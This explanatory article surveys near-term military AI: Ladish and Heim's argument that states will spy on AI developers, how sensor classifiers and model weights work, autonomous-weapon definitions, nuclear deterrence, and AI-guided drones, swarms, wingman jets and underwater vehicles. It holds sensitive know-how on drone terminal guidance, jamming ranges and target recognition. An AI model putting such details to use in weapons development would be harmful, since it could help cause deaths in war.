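# Military Uses of Near-Term AI and the Strategic Value of AI Development Secrets

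## What near-term military AI is and why its secrets matter

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, search satellite images, sift underwater sound, find flaws in an enemy's software and draw up lists of possible targets. Near-term military AI means applications like these that already exist or that engineers could build with known techniques. Private companies hold much of the knowledge behind them and publish only part of it. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ladish and Heim (2022) wrote that the United States, China, Russia, Israel and many other states are "acting as if" modern and near-term AI could improve strategic weapons systems, such as uncrewed aerial and underwater vehicles, submarine detection, missile detection and hacking tools. They argued that states that believe this will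 try to break into the organisations that develop AI.

### The argument step by step

Jeffrey Ladish then worked on the security team of the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim worked on AI governance at GovAI, a research organisation. Both wrote in a personal capacity. Their chief worry was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could match people across most intellectual work. They feared that incautious AGI developers might cause human extinction, and that such developers could get the technology through theft.

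They gave three reasons to expect theft by states. AI companies hold commercially valuable property, and investors had put $216.6 billion into them. Governments may also come to see AGI as they once saw the atomic bomb, as something a rival must not get first, and this possibility worried Ladish and Heim most. The remaining reason is military, and it does not depend on any government caring about AGI. Set out in full, it runs:

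1. States act as if near-term AI can improve their weapons, sensors and hacking tools.
2. AI developers hold non-public knowledge that bears on those improvements.
3. States spy to get military knowledge that they value and cannot obtain openly.
4. Therefore states will spy on AI developers.

The evidence for how states act lies in what governments order, fund and write into doctrine. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, the new text includes a warning that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026), writing from the US National Defense University, describe similar pressure. Other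 states promote "intelligentized warfare", in which AI runs through every domain of fighting, and this pushes US forces to adopt AI faster.

It is less obvious that AI developers know anything useful to a weapons programme. Ladish and Heim acknowledged that a spy service seeking better military AI has no need to target a laboratory working on AGI if its government thinks AGI is too distant to matter. They answered that such laboratories would produce more applications of interest to states as their systems improved. China, for example, had used automated propaganda against Taiwan's 2018 elections and might want a stronger text generator such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Codex and AlphaCode, which write computer code, might serve as hacking tools. Since then the US military has adopted the developers' products. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June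 2026 that systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops analyse large amounts of data and identify likely targets in conflicts like the war in Iran.

The post supports the premise that states steal military technology with a precedent from a list of serious security breaches compiled by Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to the list, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 US drone companies between 2011 and 2013, including major defence contractors, and stole designs and other drone technology. The case is evidence of what states are willing to steal, but those companies built aircraft, so applying it to AI developers still depends on the premise about what those developers know.

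In a 2022 post, Ladish and Heim thought it "quite likely" that states would increasingly target organisations developing AGI. They extended the warning to chip and software suppliers and to AI governance researchers who might hold strategic information. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish described the post's core problem as securing companies against the attention of states.

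The words "as if" matter to this conclusion because, as Ladish and Heim observed, perceived value drives a state's spying, even where the perception is wrong. If an intelligence service mistakenly believes that a company's image software could pick out submarine wakes from orbit, its officers will still try to recruit the company's engineers. Conversely, a government that overlooks a useful technique has no motive to steal it. A disappointing weapons trial therefore does not by itself count against the prediction, but evidence that governments had lost interest would.

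### How a trained model classifies sensor data

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Most current models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes these as layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight.

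A computer stores a drone photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The first layer of a neural network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer, which does much the same. The early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into whole objects. The last layer gives a score for each category the designers chose, such as 0.91 for "truck" and 0.06 for "tank".

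The network's weights are set by training, not by hand. They start at arbitrary values, so the scores are worthless at first. For each photograph, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct label, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over a very large number of photographs produces a network that can classify pictures it has never processed.

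The same method works for other sensors. Software can turn an underwater recording into a picture that shows how loud each pitch is from moment to moment, and a network can sort these pictures into ships, whales and submarines. A network can also sort radar echoes. For any sensor, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a find. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but raises more false alarms. A network may also miss targets that look different from its training examples. For instance, if its training photographs showed tanks only in summer fields, it may miss a tank under snow.

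### Models on weapons and models in data centres

A model's size determines where it can run. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. No single AI chip of its day could hold that much, so its operator spreads the model over several chips in a data centre. A small object detector may have three million weights, which take up three megabytes at one byte each. A processor light enough for a small drone can run the detector on many video frames a second.

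Militaries put AI models on board unmanned vehicles mainly because they cannot count on a radio link. Jamming can cut the link to a UAV, and radio does not carry through seawater, so a UUV must act mostly on its own. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (an explosive drone that can wait over an area for a target). According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, its onboard sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible. A model like this has one narrow job, which it must finish in a fraction of a second, on battery power and without human help.

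Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, suit work that can wait for an answer over a network, such as summarising intercepted messages, writing code or comparing reports from many sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and attributes much of the recent improvement to refinements after the main training run and to extra computing power at the time of use. A drone has little computing power to spare, so gains that depend on extra computing power do not transfer to it easily. Engineers can transfer other gains by training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The small model may then fit on hardware that cannot hold the original.

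### What developers keep secret

Model weights are all the numbers a model learns during training, stored as a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the research or training.

Algorithmic insights are harder to define precisely. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. These include the design of the network and the recipe for training it. They also include methods for refining a trained model, such as having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer, and methods for running a finished model more cheaply, such as storing each weight with fewer digits. An insight may exist as code,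 as an internal document or only in a researcher's memory, and some are short enough to pass on in conversation. The study excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

In the rest of this discussion, "AI development secrets" means weights, insights, and unpublished code, training data and chip designs. How much a stolen secret helps depends on what kind it is and on the chips, data and engineers the thief already has.

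### Autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The classification depends on whether the weapon or an operator chooses the target, so a weapon that can recognise a tank is not necessarily autonomous. A drone with terminal guidance, software that steers it through the last stretch of its flight, counts as semi-autonomous if an operator picked out the vehicle it hits, however sophisticated the software. The department treats a weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous even if a supervising operator can call off the attack.

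A weapon can count as autonomous under the American definition without advanced AI. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find and attack radar transmitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under that definition. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication, and that international forums have no agreed definition. NOTUS reported that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in 2026 to update the directive by early September, so the American definition may change.

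The American directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to autonomous cyber tools or unarmed platforms. It therefore does not cover a program that breaks into computers or a network that listens for submarines, although Ladish and Heim count both among the uses of AI that will attract spies.

### Tactical and strategic uses

A tactical use of AI helps one side in a particular fight, as when a drone reaches a vehicle despite jamming. A strategic use changes what a state can threaten, deter or survive. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that most discussion covers tactical applications and the ethics of autonomous weapons, and instead examines effects such as a shift in the balance between attack and defence or the faster spread of weapons to new owners. One technology can have both kinds of effect. A cheap drone that hits a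 tank has a tactical effect, but very large numbers of them may change which wars a government thinks it can win. Ladish and Heim use "strategic weapons systems" broadly enough to include drones, whereas specialists in nuclear policy normally reserve the phrase for long-range nuclear forces and the defences against them.

Finding submarines and missiles is also strategic in the narrow nuclear sense. Nuclear deterrence works through the expectation of retaliation. A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that a state expects to survive an enemy's first attack and to use in reply. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two policy analysts, says that the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia but has limited leverage over it because Russia can credibly threaten nuclear reprisal.

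An attacker trying to remove that threat would need a counterforce strike, an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains why such a strike is nearly impossible today. The attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are, and lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy the silos before their missiles launch. Ballistic-missile submarines survive by staying hidden, and mobile launchers survive by moving. Software that could reliably find them would end that protection.

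Nuclear analysts were discussing this possibility before frontier models existed. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites an estimate that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with UAVs watching from a distance, would be enough to track mobile launchers in real time despite decoys and concealment. It also discusses the argument that networks of uncrewed air, surface and underwater vehicles could put missile submarines at risk. Militaries want trained models for tasks like sorting that much sensor data.

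Missile detection can also mean spotting a missile after launch, which gives the defender warning and perhaps a chance to intercept it. Warning supports deterrence if it is accurate. Interception can weaken deterrence, because a state would have less to fear from striking first if it could shoot down most of the missiles its enemy had left to retaliate with.

Perception matters to deterrence much as it does to espionage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that an adversary's AI could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate if that AI could reliably locate submerged missile submarines. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), nuclear powers that fear losing their weapons move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. A government may react this way to a detection system that does not work,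 if it believes the system does. Horowitz (2026), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the surer a nuclear-armed state is of its second strike, the less likely it is to integrate AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

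## Uncrewed aircraft

Both sides in Ukraine launch thousands of small strike drones a week, so there are more figures on this use of AI than on most others. The most common locally built type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small multirotor aircraft that carries explosives and that a pilot steers into its target by live video. Pilots can fly these drones without AI, but engineers add AI software because the radio link tends to fail shortly before impact, when steering matters most.

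### One flight, from launch to hit

Suppose a Ukrainian crew has to hit a supply truck behind Russian lines. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how fielded systems carry out each stage of such an attack, although no single machine combined all the stages in 2025.

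Before launch, the crew loads a route and satellite images into the drone's computer. For long-range strikes, the route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints and avoids Russian air defences. Jammers along the border block satellite positioning across a strip about 60 kilometres wide, so the computer has to work out the drone's position from onboard sensors and data. It can add up the drone's movements, using motion sensors and the way the ground shifts between camera frames (visual odometry). Small errors accumulate, and a drift of 1% of the distance flown would put the drone 2 kilometres off course after 200 kilometres. To correct this, the computer compares the camera's view of the ground with the stored images and resets its position estimate to the place that matches best.

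The Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point uses this map matching for the last correction before a strike, according to its chief executive, Irina Terekh, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. These methods work only where the ground has recognisable features and the aircraft flies low enough for the camera to resolve them. The American company Skydio could at first use visual odometry only below 30 metres, but later raised that limit to 300 metres.

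Near the target, a neural network performs automatic target recognition on the video. It detects an object of interest, classifies it as a type such as a truck or a tank, and tracks it from frame to frame. CSIS reports that the working range grew from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

With lock-on, software takes over flying the drone once the pilot has selected a target. In a demonstration for CSIS by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped one switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck, another flew the drone, and a separate neural network kept refining the truck's outline. Whenever the square moves off the line of flight, the software tilts the drone to bring it back. If the truck is crossing the drone's path, the software must aim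 ahead of it. The module, a camera and a small computer board, costs $50 to $100.

Guidance over this last stretch is called terminal guidance, and it defeats the portable jammers that Russian units use to protect valuable equipment. These jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cross 300 metres, and without terminal guidance the pilot cannot steer it during that time. If the pilot locks on from 1 kilometre away, the drone no longer needs the link when the jammer cuts it. Guidance also helps where nobody is jamming, because hills and buildings can block the signal, and the link can add a delay of two to three seconds, in which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

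The human's role varies by system. Manufacturers described VGI-9 to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems. Its pilot enters a PIN to unlock the targeting function, then flies the drone to the area, using a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction through jammed zones. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and triggers the lock. After that, if the link survives, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course, for instance towards the thinner armour on a tank. By contrast, on the Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly behind up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries, software flies parts of the route and an operator flies most of the final approach by hand, following a plan of 15 to 20 pages.

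### How much guidance raises the hit rate

CSIS estimates that around 10 to 20% of drone strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% succeed with it. The figures come from Bondar's dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the numbers, but some interviewees make the systems in question, and nobody published a count of launches and hits. Success is also loosely defined. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the tank is weakest.

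The gain from guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Guidance would multiply an ordinary pilot's success rate by about five to eight, but a skilled pilot's by only 1.4 to 2.7. The study's summary, "three to four times more likely to succeed", fits only the top of its 10 to 20% range. A soldier can learn the autonomous mode in 30 minutes to a day.

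The useful number for a commander is how many drones each hit takes. If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, a hit takes 1/p drones on average. That is 6.7 drones at a 15% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%, which roughly matches CSIS's finding that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If a plain drone costs $500 (an assumed price) and the module adds $100, the average cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $800.

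The weak assumption in this calculation is that each drone hits or misses independently of the others. If the first drone missed because of a jammer or a net over the truck, the second will probably miss for the same reason, and that target will take more than 1/p drones.

### The Brave1 trial

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, tested terminal guidance on drones. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, describes the rules. Seven companies flew multirotor drones that could carry at least 2 kilograms. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed and were recommended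 for procurement.

This is better evidence than interviews, because every company flew the same scenario and someone counted the hits, but three attempts are very few. A module with hit rate p gets at least two hits in three attempts, and so passes, with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. A module that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 75% of the time passes 84% of the time. The ministry therefore learned little about any one company, including the one that failed.

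If each of the seven modules hit only half the time, six or more would pass in only one trial out of 16, so some of them probably hit more often than that. If all seven share a single hit rate, a standard 95% confidence interval for it is about 45% to 96%. That range includes CSIS's 70 to 80%, but also much lower rates. The published rules also don't mention jammers, decoys or enemy fire.

The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, while Defense Daily reported a tenfold rise in strikes. Neither version shows whether the hit rate changed, because launches may have risen just as fast. The rise does suggest that the technology is spreading quickly from a small base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones, according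 to the news site LB.ua.

Guidance only helps drones that reach the target area. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"* reported that Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 of these strike drones between 29 October and 4 November 2026 and said its forces had stopped 7,225 of them. By these figures, about one drone in 11 got through. At that rate, Russia would use about 73 drones per hit if 15% of those that got through hit their targets, and about 15 if three-quarters did. Guidance would still cut the number of drones needed per hit by a factor of five, but that number would be about 11 times higher than if no drones were stopped.

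Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) warns that one week's total, with no detail on places or methods, is not enough to judge how well these weapons perform. It puts the price of a basic Molniya at about $1,500 and that of a Lancet at up to $68,000. If the same interception rate applied to both, the cost per drone that got through would be $16,500 for the Molniya and $748,000 for the Lancet.

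### Where guidance fails

The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that recognition software does not understand a situation the way an operator does, so anything that alters the picture can mislead it. Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary and infrared cameras. Both armies set out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions and camouflage the real ones. Dense towns confuse both software and trained operators.

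CSIS also reports that AI can pick out decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. The two findings are compatible because the AI's performance depends largely on whether its training images included the trick. Ukraine's developers therefore test their models on a separate validation set, which might show a particular Russian tank in other colours, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. They also retrain the models as Russia changes its methods.

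Look-alike objects can cause errors even when nobody is trying to deceive. Software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System can label infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. But armies also use ordinary trucks and vans, and a correct label does not show who is driving. A pilot who has watched the vehicle leave a depot has information that the classifier cannot use.

Published error rates are scarce. Avengers, the defence ministry's system for analysing drone video, could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. That figure does not count false detections, which matter more when a drone attacks whatever it detects. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* reported in December 2026 that Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said automatic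 target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Another risk, according to one of the experts UNN consulted, is that a drone that goes wrong during a 200-kilometre flight could threaten friendly troops or civilians.

### Open models, battlefield data and encryption

These drones run fairly simple software. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers adapt open-source computer-vision models instead of building their own. ZIR trained its recognition model on open-source data and uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. Low development cost matters more than refined software for a drone that destroys itself on its first successful mission.

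Because onboard chips are cheap, developers train small models on small datasets, each for a narrow job, and can retrain them quickly. The Avengers team found that several small models, each fitted to one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive one. Russian engineers work under similar constraints. The Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance version of the Molniya strike drone, carries a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*, a Vietnamese report compiled from news agencies.

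Good labelled images are harder to get than code. The Avengers team began with footage from roadside cameras, which lost most of its usefulness when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped moving freely along the highways. The team then turned to drone video, wrote common labelling rules and brought in volunteers and companies to apply them, creating what it calls a universal military dataset. Vetted manufacturers can request footage that matches their drone's camera and flying height, and they train their models on it inside the ministry's protected environment so that the data does not leave. In 2026 the ministry opened another such environment, Brave1 Dataroom. Ukraine's uncrewed systems along the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month. CSIS advises countries not fighting such a war to start building datasets of enemy equipment well in advance.

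Developers also encrypt the software on board. According to CSIS, an enemy who recovers a drone can copy its hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the software much slower to reproduce. CSIS bases this on interviews, not on measurements of the delay. Encryption has a known limit, because the drone's computer must decrypt the model to run it. It also does not stop the other side from writing equivalent software. Military experts told UNN that Russian AI drones work on similar principles to Ukrainian ones, and one of them said Russia was perhaps one or two steps behind in certain areas.

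### Drones that search for their own targets

In early 2025 CSIS judged that full autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield. Both sides have since begun using drones that can look for a target after the last human command. Ukrainian crews launch the Hornet towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and its software steers it on to military targets as it finds them, according to Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, quoted in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. Brown said the system had trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. The BBC verified footage, published in one week, of at least 14 attacks on supply vehicles, according to i24NEWS's Hebrew-language report *המלחמה באוקראינה עולה שלב*. The footage confirms the strikes but cannot show whether software or an operator chose each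 truck.

In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Russian Molniya drone with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. The aircraft is made of plywood and foam, and it emits almost no radio signal for Ukrainian detectors to pick up. Beskrestnov later spoke of dozens a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Most of this evidence comes from one Ukrainian official, and Russia's defence ministry had not commented by July. Lee separately reports that Russia has used AI-equipped Molniyas to strike Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans, a larger long-range drone, against Kyiv.

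Whether a drone with no antenna is an autonomous weapon under the American definition depends on what the crew loaded before launch. Beskrestnov described a drone from Crimea that found a specific target in a Ukrainian port, and a human had presumably chosen that target. If the crew instead loads pictures of trucks and a stretch of road, the software chooses the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human always decides on the use of AI in strikes, which would be true even if the human decided only at launch. Terekh distinguishes a "man-in-the-loop", who takes part in the critical decision, from a "man-on-the-loop", who watches the system and can step in. Neither role is possible once a Molniya without a link is in the air.

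Israel's much older Harpy targets radar transmitters, which are easier to identify because they emit a distinctive signal, whereas the newer drones have to pick a truck out of a cluttered picture. US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that American special operators would be able to use thousands of autonomous one-way attack systems by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026).

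### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another while a person commands the group. The word is overused, according to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), and writers routinely apply it to large Russian raids. Swarms appeal to militaries as a way to save labour. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

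The simplest form of coordination keeps several weapons from attacking the same target. Britain's Brimstone missiles have been able to do this for more than 20 years. In a salvo, the first missile takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. Russia's V2U drones coordinate by wing colour. A drone with red wings might attack first, and an orange one behind it takes over the target if its camera shows the red one missing. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move forward out of turn and draw its followers with it.

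Ukraine's systems share more work over radio. Pasika, by the company Sine Engineering, lets FPV drones fly themselves to an area and circle there, in contact with one another, until an operator assigns them targets. Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when one operator found a target with a scout drone and left the attack to two bombers. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That total does not separate coordinated groups from single drones.

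In Gaza in 2021, Israel used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm to find Hamas groups that were firing rockets. How those drones communicated is unclear. The evidence on China is even thinner. A social-media post embedded in TV Azteca's *Así operan los poderosos enjambres de drones autónomos* (2026) describes an "Atlas" system in which one vehicle controls nearly 100 drones. That number alone is weak evidence of a swarm, because a truck can launch 100 drones in formation without the drones dividing up targets among themselves.

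Western trials better indicate the real scale of drone swarms in 2026. The British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, reports eight weeks of army experiments with eight drones. In a test in Wales by Applied Intuition, the company that led one of the two industry teams, two scouts flew ahead and the other six quadcopters tracked targets that stood in for an armoured column. A human then authorised a simulated bombing, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*. In September the American company Lockheed Martin demonstrated a defensive swarm that reshapes its formation as attacking drones change course. The company said the formation held when some drones briefly lost their connection, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*. CSIS wrote in 2025 that nobody in Ukraine had yet fielded a true swarm, in which drones communicate,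 decide and adapt together. The documented combat cases since then involve small groups of drones, with an operator still picking the target.

### Jets that fly beside fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters such as the F-35 and carry some of their weapons. Anduril builds one model, the YFQ-44A, and General Atomics builds another, the YFQ-42A. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a missile for the first time. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that the onboard software searched for the target, locked on and computed an intercept course, and that a human on the ground gave the order to fire.

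The official statement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), says that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons", but it also quotes a general who said that they can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits a pilot sets. The two statements are consistent if a human decides whether to release the weapon and software does the rest. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target existed only as data. The test therefore checked the steps from command to launch, but not how the aircraft performs against an opponent that dodges or jams.

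The YFQ-42A followed in November by firing a missile from an internal bay, which no comparable drone had done (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). An internal bay keeps the aircraft's radar signature small. Both types are in production, and the Air Force wants at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

China's nearest counterpart is the GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing that carries bombs internally. Newdick's *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Beijing publicised the aircraft's first live-fire strike and its flights with J-16 and J-20 fighters. A commentator on Chinese state television estimated its take-off weight at over 10 tonnes, according to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026). i24NEWS's *الصين تكشف تفاصيل جديدة عن طائرتها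 الشبحية GJ-11*, an Arabic-language report based on Chinese state media, says that operators direct the aircraft throughout its flight from a ground cockpit that a transport aircraft can carry, and that their training sessions can exceed six hours.

Across the four countries, the cheapest aircraft are under the least human control. A Molniya that attacks the wrong truck costs its owner $1,500, but an uncrewed jet armed with air-to-air missiles flies close to crewed aircraft on its own side and could hit one by mistake.

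| System | Function | Human's part | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya with AI (Russia) | Finds and strikes ground targets without a link | Sets the mission before launch | Statements by a Ukrainian adviser |
| V2U (Russia) | Strikes without a link; shares out targets by wing colour | Sets the mission before launch | Press and legal analysis |
| Harpy (Israel) | Finds and attacks radar transmitters | Launches it towards an area | Long-known design |
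| Gaza swarm, 2021 (Israel) | Searches for rocket crews | Unclear | Press accounts of combat use |
| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A (US) | Fly with fighters and fire air-to-air missiles | Orders each release | Controlled tests |
| GJ-11 (China) | Stealthy bombing, alone or with fighters | Directs the flight from the ground | State television |

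## Uncrewed underwater vehicles

On most strike drones, software takes over only near the target, but on an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) it has to take over as soon as the vehicle dives and handle currents, nets and breakdowns as well as the target. CSIS named extending autonomy from the air to ground, sea and undersea platforms as one of two major challenges ahead, because the technical and environmental hurdles there are more complex. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) had already urged defence researchers to be more explicit about how uncertain progress on such vehicles was.

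### Radio, sound and cable

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. Satellite navigation signals fade out almost at the surface. Very-low-frequency transmitters on land can reach a receiver tens of metres down, but they need enormous antennas, carry little information and work in only one direction. A vehicle can trail a cable back to its operator, but the cable's length limits its range.

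Sound carries much further than radio underwater, but at about 1,500 metres a second it is 200,000 times slower. An operator who queries a vehicle 15 kilometres away waits at least 20 seconds for a reply. Acoustic modems typically send a few thousand bits a second over a few kilometres, and fewer over longer distances. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-megabyte sonar image takes more than two hours to send, while a 20-byte message with a position and the label "mine" takes less than a fifth of a second. One reason to put a classifier on board is therefore that the vehicle can send its conclusion instead of the image. Even a short message makes noise, though, which an enemy's underwater microphones may pick up.

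### The tasks on board

Between satellite fixes, the vehicle navigates by dead reckoning, adding up its own movements much as a drone does under jamming. It can use a Doppler sonar instead of a camera, which bounces sound off the seabed and works out the vehicle's speed from the change in the echo's pitch. An error of 0.5% of the distance travelled would put the vehicle 8 kilometres off after 1,600 kilometres.

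Terrain matching corrects this drift by comparing the depths along the vehicle's track with a stored chart, much as map matching does for a drone. The method fails over a flat seabed or one that nobody has surveyed in detail, so good charts have military value. The head of US naval intelligence told a congressional commission that data from Chinese deep-sea mining surveys could help submarines navigate and hide (Brookes, 2026).

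Cameras are another option where the water is clear. In August 2026 researchers at China's Northwestern Polytechnical University ran 116 small vehicles in formation in a 50-metre pool, each steering by a smartphone camera, according to Engadget's *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm world record*. They covered about 500 metres in 34 minutes, or a quarter of a metre a second. The vehicles' stated range of 18 miles in eight hours implies four times that speed. The trial is evidence that cheap vehicles can keep formation without radio, but it did not test them in currents or murky water.

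A vehicle needs forward-looking sonar to avoid obstacles. A large UUV moving at 15 kilometres an hour has 24 seconds to react to a net that its sonar detects at 100 metres. The sonar emits sound, so a vehicle that has to stay hidden may use it sparingly, which raises the risk of collision.

Side-scan sonar builds a picture of the seabed strip by strip, and a neural network separates mines from rocks and rubbish on the same principle used to sort drone photographs. If an area holds 10 mines and 1,000 mine-sized rocks, a network that correctly rejects 95% of the rocks leaves 50 false contacts, and the vehicle uses battery power to inspect each one again.

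An underwater vehicle's range depends on its speed and on the power its electronics draw. Let H be the power that the computers and sensors draw, and let kv³ be the power needed to push the hull through the water at speed v, where k depends on the hull. The energy used per kilometre is then proportional to H/v + kv², which is lowest at the speed where propulsion takes half as much power as the electronics. Going faster than that shortens the range, and so does a processor that draws more power. Doubling H cuts the range by about 37%, even if the vehicle speeds up to its new most efficient speed.

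Finally, the software has to choose when to surface. At the surface a vehicle can get a satellite fix, send a report and, if it has a diesel engine, take in air and recharge, but it also exposes a mast to radar and cameras. Much of this choice needs no trained model, since a rule such as "surface at night when the position error exceeds 3 kilometres" may be enough. The choice is harder after an unexpected discovery, when the software must weigh the value of reporting it against the risk of being seen.

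### From gliders to giants

Gliders are the slowest UUVs and among the longest-lasting. Instead of a propeller, a glider has a small pump that makes it slightly heavier or lighter than water, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward motion. It can travel at roughly 1 kilometre an hour for months. According to Brookes, Chinese gliders collect ocean data that improves sonar performance, and one type, the Dolphin, carries acoustic sensors that suggest a role in finding submarines.

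Torpedo-sized vehicles can leave a submarine through its weapon tubes. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc trình làng robot chó và thiết bị diệt lôi* reports that Chinese developers showed models for 260- and 533-millimetre tubes at a 2026 trade fair in Chengdu, the largest able to dive to 3,000 metres. Technicians can add battery modules for longer trips. The makers say the vehicles can neutralise mines without direct human intervention, but this is a sales claim, not a test result. In Seif (2026), *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*, the commander of the US submarine force assigns small and medium vehicles to surveillance and mapping, and larger ones to long missions, heavy payloads and network support.

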